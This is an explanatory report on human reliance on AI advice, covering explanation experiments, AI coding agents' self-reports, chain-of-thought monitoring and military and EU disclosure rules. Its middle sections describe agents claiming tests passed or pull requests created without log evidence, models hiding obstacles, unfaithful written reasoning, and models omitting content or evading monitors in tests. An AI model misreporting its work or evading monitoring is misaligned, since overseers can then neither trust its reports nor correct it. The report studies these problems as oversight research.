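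*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same kind of explanation can help on one task and fail on another. In the first study, 27 people tried to work out the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. They were right 37 per cent of the time alone, 50 per cent after seeing the AI's answer, and 49 per cent after also seeing an explanation. Seeing the answer barely changed their confidence, but seeing the explanation raised it without making them more accurate.

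Another of the studies tested 80 people, in four groups, on LSAT logic questions with help from an AI that was right on six questions out of ten. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5 per cent right. Those who also saw an explanation written by a language model got 72.5 per cent right, above the AI's own 60 per cent. They accepted 89 per cent of its right answers, compared with 62.5 per cent without the explanation, and corrected 47.5 per cent of its wrong ones, compared with 27.5 per cent. Explanations are supposed to improve both figures, but few experiments have found that effect.

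The result needs to be replicated, because each group had only 20 people. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for accuracy and for correcting errors, which suggests a copying mistake. But the difference between the tasks makes sense, because a reader can compare each step of a verbal argument with the question, but has to match a verbal description of a visual pattern, like the written route through the maze, to the picture piece by piece.

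### Making people think first

If people skip the checking, designers can try adding *cognitive forcing functions*, which are steps that interrupt quick acceptance and push people to reason about the decision. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and diagnostic time-outs, in which a doctor pauses to reconsider before settling on a diagnosis.

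*To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared such designs with ordinary explanations. Its 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer.

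When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those with a forcing design. The forcing designs also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent. But people with no AI found it 49 per cent of the time on the same meals, so the forcing designs undid only part of the harm from bad advice.

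These designs didn't improve accuracy over all the meals. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people using them also followed the AI less often when it was right. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on which does more harm, following wrong advice or rejecting correct advice. The same was true of the simulated vehicle recommendations.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who trusted the AI more, or liked the system better, also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A designer who picks a display by asking users which they prefer could easily choose the one that leads them to accept the most errors.

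Forcing designs don't always work either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three of them failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. They were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In the vehicle experiments, neither a button for requesting reasons nor a reminder to check carefully made people more accurate.

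A 30-second wait would use up all the time the coastal operator has to deal with a stray aircraft. Forcing designs fit slower decisions better. Before launch, a crew could choose its own search area and then compare it with the planner's. When the drone sends back a photograph, the operator could mark whether it shows a person before seeing the detector's score. This might take only a few seconds per photograph, but with hundreds of photographs the operator would be doing much of the work that the detector was supposed to save.

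### From lay people to clinicians and operators

Most participants in these experiments were crowd workers or other lay people making short, low-stakes decisions one at a time. Studies of clinicians partly test whether the results apply more widely, because clinicians are trained in their subject and make similar decisions at work.

Explanations don't consistently affect clinicians' trust in AI. Rosenbacke's *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (2024) reviewed ten studies of practising clinicians. Explanations increased trust in five and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, they could increase or reduce trust, depending on how complex and coherent they were. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and some included only 10 or 13 physicians.

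Clinicians' accuracy results look much like those for lay people. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), clinicians' accuracy in diagnosing skin cancer rose from 66 to 72 per cent with AI advice, but adding explanations did not improve it significantly further. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 per cent alone to 87.7 per cent with AI predictions, and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw a saliency map, though this last increase could have been due to chance.

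A later melanoma study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), did find a benefit. The 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 per cent accuracy with plain AI advice and 82.7 per cent with explanations. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Since the same people worked under both conditions, practice may account for some of the gain. For this reason, Haag left out experiments in which participants tried several kinds of support.

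Expertise therefore doesn't seem to turn a small average effect into a large one, at least for people reading medical images. Operators differ from clinicians in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. They may supervise the same system for years and learn where its explanations mislead. An operator who knows how a swimmer looks from the air can also check a highlighted patch faster than a student could.

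However, the AIs in these experiments were often wrong 20 to 40 per cent of the time, and operational automation may fail far less often. If a detector is wrong once in a thousand detections rather than once in five, accepting a mistake must do 200 times as much harm to justify the same effort in checking. Missing a swimmer may well be that serious, but each check is also harder to justify when the operator has three other aircraft to watch.

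These experiments also mostly test explanations given at the moment of decision. Haag excluded studies that gave people explanations only after a task, to help them with the next one. The small average gain therefore doesn't show how much a crew could learn from explanations in a debriefing.

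## Can operators rely on an AI agent's own account of its work?

A crew that reviews a mission after landing needs an accurate account of what the machine did. An agent built on a language model usually writes that account itself. Such an agent takes a goal in ordinary language and works towards it with tools such as a web browser or code editor. It writes a plan before it starts, a commentary while it works and a report when it finishes. Someone who delegates a job and comes back later may read only the report.

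Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that when AI agents report on their own work, designers no longer choose the information operators receive, as most research on trust in automation assumes. A fuel gauge can be faulty, but its reading comes from a sensor in the tank, whereas an agent's report comes from the same language model that chose the actions. The model can write that the tests passed whether or not it ran them.

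The software around the agent also keeps a log of each action, such as opening a file or running a command. The agent doesn't write this log, so people can check the plan and the report against it. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to correct how the search drone's planner estimates headwind:

| Record | Written by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent | Read the wind code, correct the formula, run the tests, update the manual |
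| Log | The surrounding software | Ten actions: five file reads and five edits, with no test run |
| Report | The agent | "Corrected the wind formula. All tests pass. Updated the manual." |

### One action in eleven

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these records in a collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The agents took 355,942 actions in all. The researchers used a language model to pick out the planned steps and the claims in each report, then sorted steps, claims and logged actions into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands. Two of their measures are simple fractions:

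*Omission* = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to ÷ all logged actions)

*Divergence* = 1 − (planned steps that appear in the log in the planned order ÷ all planned steps)

In the example, the report refers to two of the ten logged actions, so omission is 0.8. Three of the four planned steps appear in order, so divergence is 0.25. The false claim about the tests affects neither figure.

Average omission across the sessions was 0.906, so a report referred to about one action in eleven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave each report to a language model without the log and had it list the actions that the report implied. These lists scored an average of 0.20 against the real logs, where 1 is a perfect match and both missing and invented actions lower the score. They conclude that a reader could recover about a fifth of the log. However, they tested no human readers, and they told the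 model not to fill gaps with likely actions. A developer would assume that an agent read a file before editing it, and so might recover more.

Agents often departed from their plans, dropping 28 per cent of planned steps on average, but these departures didn't predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Divergence alone is a poor warning sign because an agent that finds a simpler fix halfway through should abandon the rest of its plan.

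The third measure shows whether a report resembles the plan more than the log. In the example, the report's sequence (edit, test, edit) matches the plan completely, but only two-thirds of it matches the log, so the score is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. Most reports were no closer to the plan than to the log, and the median score was zero. But scores rose as agents departed further from their plans (a correlation of 0.55), and when an agent had dropped most of its plan, its report still tended to resemble that plan.

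Some of this pattern results from how the score is calculated. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, everything in the plan is also in the log, so the report can't fit the plan better than it fits the log. The score can rise above zero only when the plan and the log differ. The drift may still be real, but the correlation probably overstates it.

### The measure that failed

The researchers checked by hand the two stages that relied on a language model to read text. One of these, picking out the agents' planned steps, worked well enough. A person found 138 of the model's 171 steps in the agents' text, and the model's overall score of 0.81 was above the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set beforehand.

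The model could not reliably judge whether the log supported a claim. It agreed with a human coder on only 56 per cent of 99 claims, accepting 67 per cent of them while the coder accepted 36 per cent. Across all the sessions, the model judged 35 per cent of claims unsupported, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from that figure. Their study therefore can't show how often agents' reports are false.

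Some of the hand-checked claims were unsupported. In one report, the agent said that all tests had passed, but the commands in the log only searched through the test files. In another, the agent said it had created a pull request, a proposed set of changes for other developers to review, but the log showed it only reading existing material. Such claims could still be true, for example if someone had run the tests elsewhere, but the logs contain no evidence for them.

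### Is leaving things out a fault?

Both headline figures mostly reflect how short the reports are. A summary that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Since the researchers matched each claim to at most one action, a typical report could cover no more than 4 of the 59, or 7 per cent. "Updated all the settings files" counts as one action even if it describes 20 edits. The score for recovering the log is similarly limited, because a perfectly accurate list of four actions out of 59 would score only 0.13.

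An incomplete report is also a weak sign that the work went badly. According to the paper's abstract, omission did not depend on whether a session later needed human correction. In the results, reports did leave out 1.6 percentage points more in sessions that needed correction, but that difference is too small for a reader to notice.

Omissions that would change the operator's decision matter more. The engineer doesn't need to know that the agent opened the same file twice, but does need to know that it never ran the tests. Only about 5 per cent of the claims in the reports concerned something the agent had not done. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes evaluations for one version of this problem, in which a model conceals or misrepresents obstacles that stopped it from finishing a task.

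An agent's account of its work can easily leave out assumptions too. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that works through a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. The answer depended on this estimate, but it was one small step among many, and only three of the people noticed it.

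### How people check an agent's work

Developers who use AI agents at work rarely read everything the agents produce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) is based on interviews with 17 such developers, who relied largely on spot checks and rules of thumb. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company, and most of the group delegated fairly small tasks, which are easier to review afterwards.

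Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well such checking works in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal the error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

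People fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects. They did some extra checking in 65 cases, so inactivity wasn't the main reason they missed the others. But in 23 of these cases the checking was generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 35 cases people produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of those they misread it. For 34 of the 43 missed defects, they rated their certainty that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

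Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects and beginners 17 per cent, although each group had only six or seven people. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. The success rate rose from 28 to 51 per cent in the second half of the session, after people had seen how their first three solutions had done. They didn't check more often, but they recognised more of the defects. Learning where an agent had failed seems to have helped them more than reading its own reports of success.

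A better interface might make the right checks easier. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising an agent's work. People recognised only 39 per cent of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, the worst result of the three, compared with 65 per cent when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the display may not explain the whole gap. But people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and an overview of sensible steps can hide a mistake in carrying out one of them.

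The researchers then built an interface around the requirements and assumptions, and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. They tested it on 12 new people, who each judged four finished answers with the new interface and four with an ordinary list of steps. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Result | List of steps | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
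| Confidence, all answers (1–7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy was two more correct judgements out of 48, which could easily be chance. The reported averages also imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, though they became more confident in these mistakes.

The interface put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent reported meeting. The researchers added the ticks by hand, based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly described as complete also got a tick. An interface can make an agent's account easier to read without making it more reliable, and the ticks may have made false statements more convincing.

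### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models also write out reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. The chain of thought could reveal more than a final report, because it comes before the action and the model may need it to do the task. It can run to tens of thousands of words, so developers often have a second model, called a *monitor*, read it and flag problems. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

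A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always (A). The pattern pushed the models towards answering (A), but their explanations gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested this more directly by altering a model's reasoning, for instance by inserting a mistake, and checking whether its answer changed. The answer depended heavily on the text in some tasks and very little in others.

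An overseer doesn't always need a fully faithful account of a model's reasoning. A line such as "the tests won't run, so I'll skip them" would be very useful to the engineer even if the rest of the text bore little relation to how the model worked. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The broader term *monitorability* means how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

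By late 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was reporting that this kind of evidence was getting weaker. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected in May.

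One of these properties is how much a model has to write down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about six minutes. As this limit rises, a model can do more of its work without leaving any text for a monitor to read.

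Another question is whether a model can control what its reasoning shows. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports a reassuring result from an earlier study by OpenAI and several universities, in which 13 models altered their reasoning as instructed in only 0.1 to 15.4 per cent of cases. AISI's December tests found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over very long texts. The institute gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. In simulated tests, recent models also evaded monitoring more often than earlier ones, but the institute still considers monitoring useful.

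OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, links both changes to how developers build models. Models that predict text better after their initial training, or that have certain designs, can solve more without writing anything down. Later training by trial and error, or on text that other models wrote, can give models more control over what they write. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect indicators of monitorability but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

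Training may also be able to make a model's reasoning more useful to monitors. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a method that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, and monitorability improved in all three. It is still uncertain whether the method would work on the largest commercial models.

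An agent's written reasoning is more useful to an operator as a warning than as reassurance. If it describes skipping the tests, the operator has good reason to check the log, but reasoning that describes nothing wrong is weaker evidence that the work was sound. It will be weaker still if models write down a smaller share of what they work out. Many operators also never see the full text. Only 11.5 per cent of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any separate reasoning, typically 40 characters at a time, which suggests that the software had stored summaries.

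### What better evidence costs the operator

Logs kept outside the agent are the most direct remedy. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues that argues for activity logs and real-time monitoring that don't depend on the agent's description of itself. The main drawback is the time and skill needed to read the logs. At ten seconds an action, the median log of 59 actions would take about ten minutes to read, and the reader would have to understand every command.

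A log records what the agent did, but not necessarily what happened as a result. In one Magentic-UI run, the agent reported adding three items to a food order. The participant believed it, but the browser showed only two in the basket. Operators need a record of the result as well as the action.

Linking claims to evidence takes much less time, because a typical report has only four claims to check. The claim "corrected the formula" can link to the edit. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich argue that a claim about an outcome, such as "all tests pass", should link to the action that verified it, and that the interface should flag the claim if the log has no such action. With this flag, an operator would spot the false claim in the drone example at a glance.

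It wouldn't catch the missing refunds, because the supplied checks did pass. The operator still has to ask whether the evidence is enough to support the claim, and the green ticks suggest that a well-presented link can discourage people from asking. One participant in the same research also noticed that links direct readers to the sources the agent opened and away from those it didn't.

The third remedy is to make the agent stop for approval at chosen points. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the request has to come before the action takes effect, and that the operator needs an independent basis for judging it. If the screen shows only the agent's own description of the action, the operator has nothing there to check that description against.

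Agents averaged 65 actions per session in the logged coding sessions, so a developer who had to approve every action would have little time for anything else. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that oversight can be so burdensome that it defeats the purpose of using an autonomous agent. But only 0.3 per cent of the actions matched the researchers' list of commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. If the agent asked for approval only for those, it would make about one request every five sessions.

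The developer might give so few requests their full attention, but those requests would cover only a small part of what can go wrong. Code that ignores refunds, for example, isn't hard to undo when the agent writes it, and does damage only once a business starts using it. Approval points therefore need to cover handovers as well as dangerous commands. People may also want to do more than answer yes or no. When Magentic-UI asked for permission, some users wanted to suggest an alternative.

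A DEF CON security conference poster on the AI Village site proposes requiring operators to type what they expect the agent to do before they approve it. The software would then compare this prediction with what the agent did. This could show whether operators understand what they approve, but it would slow each approval, and the poster gives no results.

The engineer with the corrected wind formula could combine the less demanding parts of all three remedies. The agent could work without interruption until the new code was ready to go onto the drone, then stop for approval and show the test output from the log. The engineer would add one test that the agent hadn't chosen, checking that the planner gives ten minutes for the 6 km flight home in a 24 km/h headwind. If it gives any other figure, it isn't ready to fly, even if the agent reports that it is.

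## What must designers disclose to operators under current standards and rules?

Whether designers must tell a drone's crew about the limits of its wind formula depends on the drone's purpose and where it flies. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons covers armed US military drones but not unarmed search drones, even if they run the same software. In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, such as software that helps keep an electricity supply safe, but most rules for drones and airliners come from aviation law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on explanations for pilots and air traffic controllers. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has drafted a code for autonomous ships. The engineers' association IEEE publishes a voluntary standard, IEEE 7001-2021, which any designer can use.

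| Instrument | Who should receive what | When | Binding? | How to test compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Trained operators: a readily understandable interface, status feedback, and procedures for switching functions on and off | Training before use, status during use | Yes, within the Defense Department, for weapons | Trials with operators, and a senior review of some weapons |
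| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Organisations using the system: instructions on its purpose, accuracy and risks. Human overseers: the means to monitor, interpret, override and stop it | Instructions with the system, oversight during use | Yes, from the date the high-risk rules apply; purely military systems are exempt | Inspection of documents and design, with technical standards to supply the detail |
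| IEEE 7001-2021 | Users and four other groups: information graded from level 0 to level 5 | From a manual before use to continuous explanation | No, unless a contract or regulator requires it | Check that the feature for the chosen level is present |
| EASA guidance (2024) | Pilots and controllers: explanations suited to the task | When the designer can show they are useful | No, though formal specifications are in preparation | Review of the designer's evidence, and trials with users |
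| IMO code for autonomous ships | Remote crews: enough information for situation awareness | During the voyage | Voluntary at first | Simulator trials and approval of the ship |

### The Pentagon directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that choose their own targets and those that attack only targets an operator has selected. In both cases the interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by making clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will. The steering console on the destroyer *John S. McCain* failed to make almost exactly this distinction clear to its crew, though the directive wouldn't have applied because the console isn't a weapon.

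A separate clause in the directive requires designers to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The directive doesn't define "relevant personnel", so a design may satisfy the clause if an engineer can explain the targeting software, even if the soldier at the screen can't. The clause requires only what is appropriate to the possible consequences of attacking an unintended target or of an outsider interfering with the weapon.

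The military services must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities. They must also review that training periodically to make sure operators and commanders understand how the system's autonomy works and where its limits are, including when an enemy is trying to defeat the system.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. At the second review, the officials must verify that tests show the interface and training let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is the closest the directive comes to requiring proof that disclosure works.

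The review has large exemptions. It doesn't apply to weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, or to supervised systems that defend a staffed base against missiles and other objects in a sudden or massed attack. A Patriot battery like the one that shot down the Tornado would probably be exempt under one of these exceptions, but the interface and training rules would still apply to it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

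This text may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask the defense secretary how the department would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline passed in early September. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* reports that the department had still not released the revision late that month, so the 2023 text remains the latest known public version.

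### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the operation of a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for the organisation deploying it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and the measures for human oversight. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the provider of a system without that ability may have nothing to describe.

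Article 14 requires that a system's design enable the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it safely. The design must also enable them to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. In the vehicle experiments, reminding people to check carefully didn't make them more accurate, so a provider that tries to meet this duty with a warning in the manual may not improve operators' accuracy.

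The organisation deploying the system also has a duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If an operator understands a fault but has no authority to stop the machine, that would suggest a failure by the employer as much as by the manufacturer.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these articles would apply to listed high-risk uses, such as safety components in electricity supply, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the supporting technical standards weren't ready. For designers planning a product launch, the current consolidated text is a more reliable source for the deadline than the many guides written for the original dates.

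The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Articles 13 and 14 also don't apply directly to civil aircraft, including drones. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, so the Act would affect the coastal operator mainly through EASA.

### Aviation, shipping and a graded standard

EASA's 2024 concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. It separates the explanations engineers and investigators need from those pilots and controllers need while they work. For pilots and controllers, the designer decides which outputs call for an explanation and how much detail suits the task, the situation and the user's expertise. The designer also times explanations according to urgency and lets users ask for more. Users should get a warning when conditions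 become unsafe for the system.

Of the five instruments, this guidance deals most directly with Miller's objection that busy operators can't study explanations during a mission. It isn't binding, but EASA opened a consultation in November 2025 on formal specifications that draw on it.

The IMO's timetable called for a voluntary code for autonomous ships in 2026 and a mandatory one in force from 2032. Under the drafts, people supervising a ship from the shore need enough information to maintain situation awareness. The drafts also use the term "operational envelope" for the conditions in which a ship may sail in a given mode, and remote crews have to know when the ship is leaving that envelope.

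IEEE 7001 goes into more detail about kinds of explanation. It sets separate scales for users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and the lawyers and expert witnesses in a dispute. For the search drone's operator, the user levels would look roughly like this:

- Level 1: a manual describes how the drone behaves, with examples.
- Level 2: interactive training lets the operator rehearse with it.
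- Level 3: the operator can ask why the drone has just turned back.
- Level 4: the operator can ask what the drone would do if the wind rose to 30 km/h.
- Level 5: the drone explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the operator's needs.

IEEE 7001 is much easier to apply than a phrase such as "sufficiently transparent" because a buyer can specify level 3 for operators and a different level for investigators, and a tester can check whether the drone has the required feature. However, the scale ranks explanations, not the decisions people make with them, so level 5 could easily be worse than level 3 for someone watching four aircraft.

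### Limits and status, or inner workings?

Most of these duties concern what the system can do, when it is likely to fail, what it is doing now and how to stop it. None of them requires an operator to follow the calculation inside a neural network. The Pentagon's clause on explainable technology comes closest to requiring an account of a system's inner workings, but the department's AI principles, which the directive repeats, call only for relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates.

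The AI Act is less clear. A recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the articles, says that the design should enable deployers to "understand how the AI system works". Read strictly, this would be very hard to achieve for any large network. The articles express it as a requirement to provide information about the system's capacities, limitations and output. Cecilia Panigutti and colleagues argued in 2023, while the Act was still a draft, that it neither required explainable-AI methods nor banned black-box systems. The adopted wording fits that reading.

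A system built on a large neural network could therefore probably comply with all five. For the swimmer detector, the developers could disclose how many swimmers it misses in clear weather and in fog, and that it often misses people in dark clothing. They could also show a warning when spray blocks the heat camera. The crew could practise with recorded failures and switch the detector off at any time. An engineer could explain the training data and the tests, even without knowing why one photograph scored 0.8.

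Level 3 of IEEE 7001 calls for a system to answer the question "why did you do that?", and the standard's definition of transparency requires the information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour. A tester can easily confirm that the system gives an answer, but it is hard to measure whether the answer is faithful to those causes. EASA also expects designers to ensure that their explanations are valid, but there is no settled method for doing so.

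For weapons, the directive's testing rules may be a bigger obstacle than its wording on explanation. After a weapon's initial operational tests, the department must test later changes to make sure they haven't degraded critical safety features, and must identify any new operating states. This is manageable when software has a list of modes and rules for moving between them, but retraining a network can slightly change its responses to a great many images without adding a mode to list. The directive also requires evidence that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Even if retraining is quick, the tests that should follow it may be slow.

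### Words without a test

Critics object that phrases such as "sufficiently transparent" and "appropriate levels of human judgment" are too vague for anyone to tell whether a system complies. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the directive doesn't say what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides, and that its new version weakened "shall" to "will". The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't specify what this judgment would involve either.

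The vagueness is partly deliberate. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 statement to the United Nations in which the US argued that the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. The argument has some merit, because a person defending a ship against a salvo of missiles has a few seconds to act, while someone planning a strike may have days, and one fixed rule would not suit both. The EU leaves the details of its Act to technical standards for a similar reason, since the same articles cover hiring software and power grids.

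A standard can vary with the situation and still be testable in each one. The designer could state in advance what the operator must be able to do, then measure it. For a search drone, the requirement might be that trained operators notice an unsafe turn and cancel it within 30 seconds, failing no more than 5 per cent of the time. If the true failure rate were 5 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 59. So 59 trials without a failure would give reasonable confidence that the design meets the requirement. A limit of 1 per cent would require 299 trials without a failure.

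Such a test would need realistic conditions. If every third flight contains an unsafe turn, operators will be looking for one, but in service they might not see one for months. They should also have three other aircraft to watch, as they would on a real search. And 59 successes with a GPS fault are weak evidence of how the crew would handle a bad wind reading. Still, a regulator would learn more from a result like this than from a statement that the interface is "readily understandable".

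Vague definitions can also leave designers unsure what to disclose. In an example from Just Security, an operator sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't settle whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one as part of the same target group. Until someone decides that, a designer can't know whether the display should report "still pursuing the selected target" or prompt the operator for a new decision.

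The Senate committee's draft is more specific about information than about judgment. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would require adequate monitoring data for controllers, a way to intervene or terminate, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. An inspector could check whether each exists, but "adequate" would still need a definition, and a record of a neural network's "logic" might be no more than its inputs and scores. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could show where operators had lacked information. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to check that the weapons work as expected, but the article reports that this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

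Clear wording wouldn't guarantee compliance. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The tenets come from a memo and have less force than the directive. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common the problem is, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The office that helps to teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, which suggests that the staff shortage may matter as much as the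 wording.

### How the US military spoke of trust in 2026

The Defense Science Board's 2016 study tied trust to whether people could observe, predict, direct and audit a machine. The June 2026 memorandum instead describes the US military as one of the most trusted institutions in American life and traces that trust to the chain of command. Its phrase "full confidence" refers to the confidence of those who carry out missions that AI tools will be available when they need them, and it tells agencies to make sure that no company can switch those tools off or degrade them. The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the memorandum places accountability within the chain of command and not with outside regulators.

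The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" but does not mention transparency or explainability. Its definition of controllability covers some of the same ground, as it includes the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A supervisor needs a good display to do that. The memorandum drops any request for the reasons behind an action, and it isn't yet known whether the revised directive will keep its clause on explainable technology.

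Military planners were also preparing for operators to do more watching and less approving. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine approved in April that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine a possible future. According to the summary in Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, the doctrine also warns the military against depending excessively on AI results without human control.

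If that happens, operators will depend less on reasons given before an action and more on status displays and warnings that leave them time to stop it.

International rules seem unlikely to fill the gap soon. According to IANS, at UN talks in Geneva in September, the United States and Russia secured the removal of draft requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable and reliable and that humans review targets identified by AI. The draft framework also lost its references to explainability and traceability, though it still treats human control and judgment as necessary for complying with international law. In November the countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028* reports that they avoided "negotiate" because some governments rejected the word, and that the instrument may not be legally binding.

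## Must an operator understand a system in order to trust it?

Current rules mostly require designers to disclose a system's limits and status. The slogan that operators must understand a system before they can trust it is a stronger demand. Its supporters seldom write the argument out, but it seems to go like this:

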